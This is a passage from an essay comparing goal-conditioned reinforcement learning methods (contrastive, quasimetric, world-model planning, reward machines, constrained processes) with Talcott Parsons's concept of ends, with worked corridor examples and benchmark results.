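eᶠ = P(g | s, a) / P(g)

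The score measures how much more likely g is after this action than in general. P(g) is the same whatever the agent does next, so the action with the highest score is the one that makes g most likely.

For example, suppose cell 4 makes up 20 per cent of the agent's experience, but 30 per cent of the later states after a step right from cell 2 and 10 per cent after a step left. The ideal scores for the two steps are the logarithms of 30/20 and 10/20, or about 0.41 and −0.69, so the agent steps right. The training uses no reward for reaching cell 4, and it also gives the network scores for the other cells.

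These probabilities assume that after the action, the agent goes on behaving as it did when it collected the data. A new policy that picks high-scoring actions should do better, and it can then collect data for another round. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round approximately improves the policy if the classifier is perfect and the training data passes through an extra filter. They left the filter out of their main experiments because it could hurt performance.

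The hardest robot task was to move an object from one bin to another. Only the contrastive agent solved it when given exact positions. When given camera images, it succeeded less than half the time, while the other methods made no progress. A version of the contrastive agent that also imitated the recordings scored 73 and 72 in the two medium mazes and 49 and 54 in the two large ones.

### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

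Kaelbling's table of distances gave the number of steps to every goal, and in a world without chance those numbers have a useful property. The shortest way from cell 0 to cell 4 can't be longer than the shortest way to cell 2 plus the shortest way on from there. In general, for any states s, w and g,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

The minimum number of steps from one state to another obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third state can't make the route shorter. Unlike an ordinary distance, this number can depend on the direction of travel, since a car may take fewer steps to roll down a hill than to climb back up. A distance that obeys the triangle inequality but can differ by direction is called a quasimetric.

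Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, use a network whose outputs always obey the triangle inequality. In training, they push states as far apart as possible, except that when a recording contains a step from s to s′, the distance from s to s′ can't exceed the cost of that step. They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop moving when the shortest chain is taut, and its length is then the distance between them.

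In the corridor, the step from cell 2 to cell 3 has length 1, and so does the step from cell 3 to cell 4. By the triangle inequality, the distance from cell 2 to cell 4 is therefore at most 2, and the pushing makes it exactly 2. This works even if the two steps come from different attempts and the agent wasn't aiming for cell 4 in either.

Wang and colleagues prove that the best values for reaching goals always form a quasimetric once their sign is reversed, and conversely that every quasimetric corresponds to the best values in some environment. If there is only one goal, the values can be any numbers. Their method still uses reward, because the environment gives a negative reward for each step. But if that reward is always -1, it contains no information about any particular goal. Their derivation assumes that actions have no random effects.

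### Planning toward a picture

The methods above learn how states relate over many steps. A system can instead learn to predict only what happens next, and work out how to reach a goal once it is given one. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a system that does this with a robot arm, using a photograph of the desired result as the goal.

Its encoder, a network trained on more than a million hours of internet video, turns an image into a large grid of numbers. A second network, a world model, takes the grid for the current image, the position of the robot arm and a possible action, and predicts the grid for the next image. It learned from about 62 hours of robot video that included arm positions but no rewards, task names or record of which attempts succeeded.

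To act, the system encodes the goal image as z_g. It then draws 800 random actions and predicts the result of each. It measures how far each prediction ẑ is from the goal by adding up the differences between corresponding numbers:

cost = ‖ẑ − z_g‖₁

It keeps the actions with the lowest costs, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new picture, and starts again. Choosing each action takes 16 seconds.

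The researchers tested the system in two labs that were not in its training data, running each task ten times in each lab. With the planner, the arm always reached a given position, and it grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent. Octo, an earlier model that they had trained further by goal-conditioned imitation, grasped the cup in 15 per cent of trials and never grasped the box. When the task was to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the planner succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with the cup and 65 per cent with the box, while Octo succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent.

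For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers had to supply not only the final image but also one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The system switched between these images after a fixed number of steps. Without the extra images, a planner that looks only one action ahead has trouble, because reaching for the object may not make the scene look any more like the final image. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked.

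In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained larger world models on recordings from 12 kinds of robot and gave the planner only a picture of the final state, with no intermediate images. They made the picture by running a preset motion and placing the object by hand, so the goal state had already existed once. With the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, a real arm grasped objects in 67 per cent of trials, lifted them in 50 per cent, and completed pick-and-place in 27 per cent. With a model about half that size, the rates were 60, 30 and 21 per cent.

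In simulation, success rates can be much higher. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 per cent on a two-room navigation task, 98 per cent on a pushing task and 87 per cent on moving a cube.

The main weakness of this approach is that a state can look close to the goal and still be many steps away. Zholus and colleagues put a kitchen appliance between a simulated arm and its target. With small world models, the arm typically got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. With larger models trained to predict ten steps ahead, it learned to go around. Another remedy is to change the encoder. According to *VJEPA* (2026), Destrade and colleagues shape the encoded space so that distances in it approximate goal-conditioned values, which makes the planner's measure of closeness more like a quasimetric.

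### Which goals are still out of reach

OGBench is a set of simulated tasks in which an agent learns only from recordings and then has to reach a given state. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) compares methods on five of the hardest OGBench tasks. The table gives the success rates of four of them in per cent. DCRL is Jeon and Lee's own method, and SHARSA is hierarchical, meaning that one part of the agent sets subgoals for another.

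| Task | Contrastive | Quasimetric | SHARSA | DCRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking through a giant maze | 62 | 3 | 42 | 93 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 1 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 87 |
| Arranging four cubes | 22 | 0 | 74 | 37 |
| Arranging eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 17 | 1 | 55 | 64 |

The contrastive result in the maze is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 42 points. The quasimetric method fails almost completely on these tasks despite its guarantees, which assume that the network can represent the true distances and that training finds them. This is hard when a goal is thousands of steps away.

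*Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of why distance matters so much. Suppose an agent's estimates of distance are typically off by 10 per cent, and it has to choose between a place five steps closer to the goal and one five steps further away. If the goal is 100 steps away, the agent compares distances of 95 and 105, and has a 24 per cent chance of choosing the wrong place. At 500 steps the chance is 44 per cent, little better than guessing. The paper's method avoids these comparisons by repeatedly replacing a distant goal with a closer one, until the agent estimates that it can get there directly.

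DCRL works out long distances from short ones. It defines the value of a goal n steps away as γⁿ, so values multiply along a route. With γ = 0.9, going from cell 0 to cell 2 is worth 0.81, as is going from 2 to 4, so going from 0 to 4 is worth 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66. DCRL repeatedly splits each recorded route in half until it reaches single steps, and learns the values of the short pieces before the long ones. In the giant maze, learning in the opposite order lowered its success rate from 93 to 18 per cent. A separate rule joins pieces of different recordings to find shorter routes.

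Tasks can be difficult for reasons other than length. Jeon and Lee note that the cube tasks need fewer steps than the giant maze, yet DCRL does much worse on them than SHARSA does. With eight cubes to arrange, every method they tested failed at least 85 per cent of the time. DCRL also does poorly when a robot has to complete several different tasks in a row. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, it completed all four tasks in a sequence in 8 per cent of attempts. The best hierarchical method did so in 3 per cent, and the other methods without a hierarchy never did.

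### Is the score a reward by another name?

A defender of reward can point out that most of these agents still choose actions by comparing single numbers. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) reduces the differences between two encoded images of 327,680 numbers each to one cost. Zholus and colleagues' planner does much the same, and they call the negative of the distance a "return".

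For contrastive learning, the defender can show mathematically that pursuing a goal is equivalent to maximizing a reward. In the successor representation, the value of a state is the sum of M(s, s′)w(s′), its predicted visits to each state s′ multiplied by the reward for arriving there. If the reward is 1 for arriving at g and 0 for arriving anywhere else, only one term remains, and V(s) = M(s, g), the predicted visits to g. Multiplying this by 1 − γ gives the discounted probability that contrastive learning estimates, except that contrastive learning takes the first action as given. Eysenbach and colleagues prove the equivalent result for actions. Similarly, quasimetric distances, like Kaelbling's, are returns for a reward of −1 per step, with the sign reversed.

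The opposing view is that the agent calculates these numbers itself, from a description of a future state and what it has learned about the environment, rather than being given them. Eysenbach and colleagues define a reward to analyse their method, but the method never estimates or uses it. The table below shows what each method needs.

| Method | What it learns from | How it selects an action |
| --- | --- | --- |
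| Q-learning with relabelled goals | A reward for matching g | Highest predicted return |
| Goal-conditioned imitation | Recorded actions and later states | Action that tended to precede g |
| Contrastive learning | Real and random later states | Highest score for g |
| Quasimetric learning | A cost per step, the same for every goal | Shortest learned distance to g |
| Planning toward a picture | Recorded actions and the images that followed | Predicted image closest to g |

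Some of the disagreement comes from loose use of the term "reward-free". *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes its recordings as reward-free, then defines a reward of 1 when the state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. These statements are consistent because the recordings contain no rewards and a program adds them during training. Contrastive learning is reward-free in a stronger sense, because its training uses no rewards at all. The network does learn from labels that mark examples as real or random, but a real example gets the same label whether the later state is a success or a disaster.

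For any fixed goal g, an ideal contrastive or quasimetric agent ranks actions in the same order as an agent maximizing some reward. So learning without rewards doesn't let these agents pursue ends that no reward can express. For instance, no choice of goal state would make either agent follow the delivery company's rule about average fuel use.

Finding a reward that matches an agent's preferences doesn't establish whether the agent is guided by rewards or by a description of a future state. Bowling and colleagues showed that any preferences satisfying the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms match some reward, if the reward can depend on the whole history. A person with perfectly consistent preferences would therefore act as if maximising a reward, whatever was going on in their mind.

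The equivalence also doesn't cover every method. The imitator that goes left from cell 2 half the time doesn't maximise the return for reaching cell 4, and it doesn't calculate a score. The planner that gets stuck behind an appliance minimises a distance between encoded images, which can differ greatly from the number of steps to the goal. One could define a reward as the negative of that distance, but this would only rename what the planner already minimises.

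The method that Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dual Advantage Fields* is harder to classify. Like Schaul and colleagues, they calculate values from one list of numbers for the state and another for the goal. They point out that the goal's list then shows how much the value rises with each number in the state's list. In one example, a robot has to put a cube in a certain place. Before the robot has the cube, the best direction for the gripper is towards the cube, not its destination, and their method finds this direction from the goal's list. So the list resembles a set of reward weights as much as a description of where the cube should end up. Still, the agent computes it from the goal state, and a new goal gives a new list without any new rewards.

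Bowling and colleagues' reading of the reward hypothesis for subjective goals allows the agent to compute the reward itself. A defender of the hypothesis who adopts this reading can accept everything the opponent says about where the reward comes from. But the hypothesis then no longer conflicts with the idea that the agent pursues a represented state, because the reward could measure how close the agent is to that state.

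The corridor agent that learned to avoid cell 4 showed that a goal input alone doesn't make an agent seek the goal. A contrastive agent seeks g only because its designers have it choose the action with the highest score, and this rule serves part of the purpose that reward serves in other agents.

Which action the agent picks also depends on the measure its designers choose. Suppose one action takes the agent through g on the next step but never back again, and another gets it there on the third step and lets it stay. With γ = 0.9, the discounted probability of being in g is 0.1 for the first action and 0.81 for the second, so a contrastive agent picks the second. A quasimetric agent picks the first, because a distance of 1 is less than a distance of 3. For Parsons, an end can be either bringing a state about or maintaining it. The description of g is the same in both cases, so it doesn't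 determine which of them the agent is supposed to do.

### Asking for a return

The desired total reward can itself be the goal input, as in upside-down reinforcement learning (2019) and Decision Transformer (2021). Both train a network to predict which action the recorded agent took, much as in goal-conditioned imitation, but the network receives the total reward that the agent went on to collect instead of a later state. After training, a user asks for a high total, and the agent takes the actions that usually preceded such a total in the recordings.

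Such an agent isn't designed to maximise reward. A user could ask it for a mediocre score, and a well-trained agent would try to deliver one. It can also fail to achieve the requested score, just as a robot arm can fail to put a box where g requires. In these respects, a requested return behaves like a goal.

When outcomes depend on chance, asking for a high return can be a mistake. In the earlier maze with γ at 0.99, the short cut leaves the agent stuck half the time. It returns 0.99 when it succeeds, while the safe route returns about 0.90. In every recording with a return of 0.99, the agent took the short cut, so an agent asked for 0.99 copies those lucky attempts, even though the short cut's average return is only about 0.50. Goal-conditioned imitation has a milder form of this problem. If half of the recorded agents tried each route, a third of those that got out took the short cut,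 so the imitator takes it a third of the time.

A return is also less informative than a state. In Eysenbach and colleagues' comparison, Decision Transformer, which is given a target return, scored 1 or less in all four medium and large mazes, while goal-conditioned imitation scored between 32 and 67. The two methods use different networks, so the difference in input may not explain the whole gap. But an agent in these mazes gets a reward only at the target, so a recording that ends anywhere else contains no success to copy. An imitator with a goal input can still learn from that recording how to reach the place where it ended.

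Someone who wants to earn a certain amount of money by Friday has an end in Parsons's sense. A requested return could describe that kind of end, but it can't describe most others. In the corridor, an agent in cell 2 that is asked for a return of 0.9 goes right if it learned with the reward in cell 4, and left if it learned with the reward in cell 0.

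## Is a goal state the same thing as an end?

A state in a Markov decision process includes everything about the present that matters for what happens next, whether or not anyone cares about it. A state of affairs can be much less specific. "The box is on the shelf" leaves open where the robot's arm is, how fast it is moving and what else is on the shelf.

One state of affairs usually covers many states. Suppose a robot works at a table with 25 squares, and a box and the robot's gripper can each be at any of them. There are 25 × 25 = 625 states, and the box is on square 7 in 25 of them. Someone who wants the box on square 7 doesn't care which of those 25 they get. But if the agent accepts only complete states as goals, the user has to choose one, and the agent treats the other 24 as failures. It may put the box on square 7 and then keep working until its gripper is at the chosen square too.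 Goal photographs have the same drawback, because a picture of a cup on a shelf also shows the arm in a particular position.

### Goals as sets of states

Andrychowicz and colleagues avoid this by giving each goal g a test that returns 1 for every state that satisfies the goal and 0 for every other state, so g stands for a set of states. They pick an achieved goal for relabelling with a mapping, m, from states to goals. In their simplest example, a state is a pair of coordinates (x, y) and only x matters, so m(x, y) = x. A goal of 3 then covers (3, 1), (3, 8) and every other point where x is 3.

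For their robot arm, a state includes the angle and velocity of every joint, and the position, rotation and velocity of every object. The mapping keeps only the three coordinates of the object that the arm has to move. A state satisfies the goal if

‖m(s) − g‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the permitted distance from the target.

A mapping can also leave out too much. If the object were a cup, it could have the same coordinates upside down as upright, so the test would accept either. In the task where the arm hits a puck towards a distant target, the mapping drops the puck's speed. The goal therefore doesn't require the puck to be at rest, and a puck that shoots through the target satisfies it for a moment. The agent has a reason to make the puck stop there only because it gets a reward of −1 for every step the puck is elsewhere.

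Another way to describe a set of states is with logic. In the planning problems that Ståhlberg and Geffner study, a state is a list of facts, such as on(a, b), which means that block a is on block b. A goal is also a list of facts, and a state satisfies the goal if it contains all of those facts. For example, any state with a on b and b on c satisfies the goal "on(a, b) and on(b, c)", wherever the other blocks are.

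One paper compares three ways of choosing a substitute goal after a failed attempt. The first uses the complete final state. The second uses the largest part of the original goal that the agent achieved, which doesn't help when the goal is a single fact. The third uses a part of the final state that resembles the original goal but involves different blocks. It starts from a pattern such as "on(X, Y) and on(Y, Z)", where X, Y and Z can be any three different blocks. With six blocks, 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 towers fit this pattern. Languages with such variables are called first-order. The second and third methods, which keep only part of a state, both learned policies that worked on large problems, because they produced easy goals first and harder ones later.

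A child who wants to build a tower and doesn't mind which blocks go into it has an end much like the pattern with variables. A list of particular blocks doesn't describe that end, and a complete final state describes it even less well.

Sets are also easy to combine, because the states that satisfy two goals are those in both sets. Abel and Ho show why an agent should combine its goals before it chooses what to do. They imagine a rat that knows one good route to a large cheese by way of a small blue one, and another by way of a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones, but if it combines the goals first, it can plan a route that collects all three.

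### The difference an actor makes

Parsons had a different reason for treating an end as less than a complete future state. In passages that Proctor quotes, Parsons defined the concrete end as "the total anticipated future state of affairs". Much of that state would have come about anyway, so he thought it couldn't all be due to the actor. He defined the end in the analytical sense as the difference between the state the actor anticipates and the one that would predictably have followed "without the agency of the actor having intervened".

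When the student hands in a paper, the concrete end includes the teacher's desk, which would be there anyway. The analytical end is only that the paper is on the desk. Parsons's own example is pleasure. Someone who acts for pleasure relies on inherited mechanisms that make certain things feel good. The pleasure is part of the concrete end, but the actor did nothing to create those mechanisms.

A goal space and an analytical end leave things out for different reasons. The robot's mapping omits whatever the designer doesn't care about, such as the position of the arm, while Parsons excludes from the end anything that doesn't depend on the actor, even if the actor cares about it a great deal.

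A goal state doesn't include such a comparison. Suppose two cleaning robots both have the goal of a dry floor by noon. One works in a heated room, where the floor usually dries by itself, and the other works in a cold room.

| Room | Chance of a dry floor if the robot does nothing | Chance if it mops | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heated | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cold | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

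Judged by how often it reaches its goal, the robot in the heated room is much better, and would be even if it never moved. Judged by the difference it makes, the robot in the cold room is eleven times better. Parsons gives no formula, but for an agent with policy π we could write the difference as

Δ(g) = Pr(g | π) − Pr(g | π₀)

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing.

Parsons requires an end to differ from where the situation's "trends of development" are leading, rather than from its current state. Andrychowicz and colleagues discard starting positions in which the object is already at the target, but this wouldn't exclude a puck that is already sliding towards the target and would reach it without the agent's help.

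When an agent's starting situation and goal are fixed, leaving out the comparison with inaction doesn't change which policy is best. The chance of success under inaction doesn't depend on what the agent does, so subtracting it lowers every policy's score equally, and the robot in the heated room should still mop. The comparison matters when the goals vary. Without it, an agent that could choose its own goals, and wanted to achieve as many as possible, would do very well by choosing tomorrow's sunrise, which will happen whatever the agent does.

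Relabelling raises a practical version of this problem, which *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses. In the paper's example, a robot has to move a block across a large room. An untrained robot rarely touches the block, so the block usually ends up where it began. Relabelling counts each of these attempts as a success at getting the block to that place, so the robot learns mainly from examples of leaving the block alone. Those examples are useful when the block is already at its target, but that almost never happens in the real task.

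Chuck and colleagues therefore keep only attempts in which the robot's actions affected the block. Their test compares what happened with what would have happened if a possible cause had been absent. Object i affects object j in a given step if

p(s′ⱼ | s) ≠ p(s′ⱼ | s without i)

where s′ⱼ is the next state of object j. Nobody can observe the world without object i, so they train a network to predict it. Checking whether the target object had moved would be simpler, but it would fail in air hockey, where the puck keeps moving whether or not the robot hits it. In their tests, selecting attempts in this way made learning up to four times as efficient.

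Removing an object is not quite the same as inaction. Suppose a ball rolls into a stationary gripper and stops. The ball would have rolled on without the gripper, so by the test, the gripper affected it. But the robot did nothing, so comparing its behaviour with inaction gives a difference of 0. Parsons seems closer to the comparison with inaction, since he counts the actor's body as part of the situation.

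Inaction isn't always the right baseline either. A goalkeeper may stand still on purpose because the ball is coming straight at them. A natural alternative for a goal-conditioned agent is to compare its behaviour given g with its behaviour given another goal. If the goalkeeper would have walked off if given a different goal, standing still made a difference. The result then depends on which other goal we choose for the comparison.

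It also matters who makes the prediction. Proctor concludes that the end in Parsons's analytical sense is something other than the actor's intention, although Parsons still classes it as subjective. Suppose someone feeds a fire, not knowing that a housemate was about to do it. An observer who knows about the housemate will predict that the fire would have stayed alight anyway. On that prediction, feeding the fire makes no difference that could count as the end, yet the person clearly had one. The definition fits better with the rest of Parsons's scheme if the prediction is the actor's own, even when it is wrong.

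### Ends that no single state captures

For Parsons, keeping a fire alight is an end, but it doesn't require reaching a new state, because the fire is already burning at the start. If an attempt finishes as soon as the current state matches the goal, this one is over before the agent has done anything. Other ends concern the order of events, or something that must not happen along the way. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. When he finished, his car was in one space, as it would have been after any other visit, so its position didn't show that he had achieved his end.

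What these ends have in common is that they pick out a set of histories. Linear temporal logic is a language for describing such sets. It starts with statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the fire is lit", and adds a few operators:

- ◇p means that p is true now or at some later step.
- □p means that p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q means that q is true now or later, and p is true at every step until then.

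The usual signs for "and" (∧) and "not" (¬) complete the language. The table gives four examples.

| End | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Get out of the maze | ◇exit |
| Keep the fire alight | □lit |
| Visit the bank and afterwards the shop | ◇(bank ∧ ◇shop) |
| Get out without touching lava | ¬lava U exit |

Only the first of these is an ordinary goal set.

In a longer example from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, an agent moves around an office divided into squares. It has to fetch coffee and take it to a certain room without stepping on any of the decorations, which would break them. A first attempt at a formula might be

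◇(coffee ∧ ◇room) ∧ □¬decoration

This is stricter than the task, because it forbids the agent from ever stepping on a decoration, even long after the coffee has arrived. A more accurate version is

¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U room))

The agent must avoid decorations until it gets the coffee, and then go on avoiding them until it reaches the room.

A formula by itself doesn't give an agent a reward after each step, so Toro Icarte and colleagues use a reward machine, a small diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. The machine for this task has two stages, not counting the end.

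| Stage | What happens | Next stage | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coffee yet | Agent reaches the coffee | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Agent steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | Agent reaches the room | End | 1 |
| Carrying coffee | Agent steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

Anything else leaves the stage unchanged and earns nothing. The agent gets 0 if it passes through the room on its way to the coffee, and 1 when it returns to the same square with the coffee. No Markov reward on squares alone could do this. Adding the stage to the agent's state makes the reward Markov again, just as adding the last direction did on the ring. An office of 100 squares then has 200 states, not counting the terminal state.

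Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide the reward function from the agent, since somebody has to program it anyway. An agent that can inspect the reward machine has access to the two-stage structure of its task. It can also compute the reward a step would have earned at the other stage, so it can learn something about delivering coffee from visiting the room when it isn't carrying any.

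Reward machines have a finite number of stages, which limits what they can keep track of. A machine can reward an agent for ringing a bell three times, because counting to three takes only a few stages, but it can't reward an agent for visiting the café exactly as often as the library, because the number of visits has no limit. Other tasks are possible but need very large machines. If a driver may use the ten spaces in a car park in any order, the machine has to distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of spaces already used.

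Some of these ends can still be described as sets of states if the state includes more detail. If the state includes whether there is coffee in the room and whether each decoration is intact, the agent's task is to reach any state with coffee in the room and no broken decorations. A broken vase is evidence of what happened earlier, but parking in a space usually leaves no evidence, so Wild's end depends on someone keeping a record.

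### Goals as programs

Davidson and colleagues use a richer language to describe goals that people invent. They asked people to make up a single-player game, with a scoring system, in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys. This gave them 98 games, many of which involved throwing balls or stacking blocks. In one, the player throws a block onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

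The researchers translated each game by hand into a short program. One part describes what the player has to do, using words such as "then" and "until", and another describes how to calculate the score. Some programs also include instructions for preparing the room or a rule for when the game ends. An interpreter that supports nearly all of this language can calculate how many points someone earned from a recording of them playing.

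Davidson and colleagues call the output of such a program a reward, but it differs from the reward a standard agent receives. The program describes what counts as success, and the reward comes from comparing that description with what happened. Someone could tell a throwing game from a stacking game by reading the program, but not from the rewards alone.

People also reuse some parts of the programs often. The five most common structures made up 47.5 per cent of all those in the games, while half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. Davidson and colleagues built a model that combines such parts into new games. In a study, 100 people judged new games of familiar kinds about as human-like as the real ones. They rated new games of unfamiliar kinds about 1.4 points lower on a five-point scale. This is some evidence that the language captures what people's games are like, though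 people need not represent their games as programs.

It is weaker evidence about ends in general, because the participants had to include a scoring system. Davidson and colleagues reply that any goal can be scored by awarding points for achieving it. This is true, but it makes the score an addition to the goal. They also left out six unclear games and two that were too complicated, and they acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. Many of the ends that interested Parsons are at least as vague.

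### Keeping the standard separate

Parsons separates the end from the normative orientation, but the textbook's robot arm receives a single number that combines its reward for placing objects with its penalty for jerky movement. Suppose the arm can work smoothly, moving 6 objects an hour with 2 units of jerk, or fast, moving 10 objects an hour with 9 units. If each object adds 1 to the reward and each unit of jerk subtracts 0.5, smooth work scores 6 − 1 = 5 and fast work scores 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, so the arm works fast.

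A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. The agent receives a reward r and, separately, a cost c, and has to

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] while keeping E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

where d is a limit that the designer sets. If we ignore discounting and set a limit of 4 units of jerk an hour, the arm must work smoothly, however many objects it could move by working fast.

The designer could get the same result here by subtracting 1 for each unit of jerk, since smooth work would then score 4 and fast work 1. But if a better gripper let the arm move 20 objects an hour with the same 9 units of jerk, fast work would score 11 and the arm would become jerky again. Enough extra objects can always make up for the jerk under a penalty, but not under a limit. Like the delivery company's fuel limit, a limit on jerk can go beyond what a Markov reward expresses, but in Abel and Ho's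 comparison of goal languages, constrained processes still allow an agent to compute values step by step.

How well the separation works depends on what the designer chooses to limit. Abel and Ho give the example of someone who wants to run the Boston Marathon without getting injured. Avoiding injury could equally be a standard for choosing a training plan or a second end. In either case, the designer can represent injury mathematically as a cost.

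Not every limit on behaviour is a norm in Parsons's sense, either. In a passage that Proctor examines, Parsons discusses soldiers who obey their commanding officers. A soldier might obey to win a battle, because of an inherited tendency to submit, or because of a belief that soldiers ought to obey. For Parsons, only the belief is a norm in the analytical sense, but a constrained process that limits disobedience to zero fits all three soldiers. Parsons describes the belief as a sentiment that obedience is "an end in itself", which suggests that he also found it hard to keep norms and ends completely separate.

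### States that depend on the goal

All these approaches begin with states and use them to describe a goal. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Nadav Amir, Stas Tiomkin and Angela Langdon propose the reverse. They argue that people and animals have no single correct way to divide the world into states, because what is worth distinguishing depends on what they are trying to do. For example, someone crossing a busy road needs to notice the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi there needs to notice which taxis are free.

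Like Bowling and colleagues, they treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which they call experiences. Two distributions, A and B, belong to the same telic state if the agent likes them equally:

A ~ B if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A

"Telic" comes from the Greek word for an end. Suppose there are six ways to walk to a park. If someone only wants to get there, all six routes belong to one telic state. If they also want coffee from a café on some of the routes, the same six routes divide into two telic states, one with coffee and one without.

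A telic state is therefore a group of whole histories that differ only in details that don't matter to the goal, whereas a state in a Markov decision process describes a single moment. Grouping histories this way is close to treating an end as a set of histories, except that the agent ranks all the groups instead of only dividing histories into successes and failures.

In practice, no agent can detect tiny differences in probability, so Amir and colleagues let an agent treat two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by no more than a small amount, ε. But the distributions then no longer divide into separate states. With ε = 0.1, for example, a 50 per cent chance of success is equivalent to 58 per cent, and 58 is equivalent to 66, but 50 is not equivalent to 66.

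Amir and colleagues expect their approach to help most with long sequences. Suppose a rat gets food only after visiting several places in order, with time limits between them. An ordinary Markov state would have to record every visit and every interval. They predict that an agent with telic states would learn faster if its representation of the goal is detailed enough. Much of the predicted advantage comes from that detailed representation, because a reward machine for the same task would also specify what the agent has to remember.

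The proposal conflicts with Parsons's separation of end and situation. He objected to theories that derive ends from the situation. Amir and colleagues instead derive the actor's description of the situation from the end.

Part of the conflict disappears on a closer reading of Parsons. He divides the situation into means and conditions according to what the actor can alter "in conformity with his end", so the division depends on the end. He also says that a theory of action can ignore the iron and carbon atoms in a bridge and consider the bridge only as a means or condition. A walker who groups the routes to a park by whether they pass a café does something similar.

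Parsons does need some facts to hold whatever the actor wants. If a gate on one of the routes is locked, the walker can't get through, however they group the routes. The mathematics of telic states allows for such facts by including an environment, which gives the probability of each observation after any sequence of events and doesn't change with the goal. The walker needs a model of that environment to work out which routes lead to the park, and Amir and colleagues assume the agent has one. So the goal determines how the agent groups what could happen, but not what would happen if it took a particular route.

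A more serious disagreement concerns how an agent chooses its goals. Amir and colleagues suggest that an agent could prefer goals whose telic states it can reach through a series of small changes to its behaviour. At the start of a chess game, for example, controlling the centre is a more useful goal than checkmate, because nobody can plan that far ahead. This is sensible in chess, but an agent that chose all its goals this way would be fitting its ends to its abilities, and Parsons counted the abilities an actor can't change among the conditions of action.

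## Does a goal input count as something the agent envisages?

An agent can respond correctly to a description of a goal without predicting anything. The goal-conditioned agent in the corridor chooses its steps using a value for every pair of cell and goal. Suppose someone copies only the choices into a new table and deletes the values. The table has 20 entries, one for each pair of a cell and a goal elsewhere in the corridor, and every entry is either "left" or "right". An agent that follows this table still reaches every goal by the shortest route.

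With the goal g = 4, the agent finds the entry for its current cell, steps right, and then looks up the entry for the next cell. No entry contains information about where a step leads, how far away cell 4 is, or whether the agent will get there. If someone puts a wall between cells 3 and 4, the agent walks to cell 3 and then pushes against the wall forever. It fails to reach its goal, but it isn't wrong about anything, because it has no expectation about what a step to the right will do. A planner whose map didn't include the wall would have wrongly predicted that it would arrive in cell 4.

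The agent that still has its values is a middle case. Its value of 0.9 for cell 2 and goal 4 is a prediction of how soon it will arrive, but not of anything it will pass on the way. So three agents can take the same steps towards the same goal while one predicts nothing, another predicts an arrival time, and the third predicts a whole route. People disagree about which of them, if any, envisages the goal.

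### Purpose as the correction of errors

According to one tradition, all three have a purpose. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour by looking only at an object's inputs and outputs. Their essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. The torpedo steers by negative feedback, meaning that its remaining error with respect to the target controls its course.

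They argue that people work in a similar way. Someone who lifts a glass of water doesn't command particular muscles to contract, and "what we select voluntarily is a specific purpose, not a specific movement". This fairly describes how a user operates the agent with the 20-entry table. The user selects cell 4 and the movements follow. If someone moves the agent to cell 0, it heads right again, so its behaviour also depends on its remaining error.

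Rosenblueth and colleagues do distinguish behaviour that involves prediction. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone. The table agent, like the amoeba, makes no predictions. But they treat prediction as a refinement of purpose, not a requirement for it.

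In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the thing someone is looking for may not exist. When a person searches the fridge for milk and there is none, no signal from the milk can be guiding the search. Taylor also criticised much else in the essay, including its definition of behaviour. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, that he seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in their paper.

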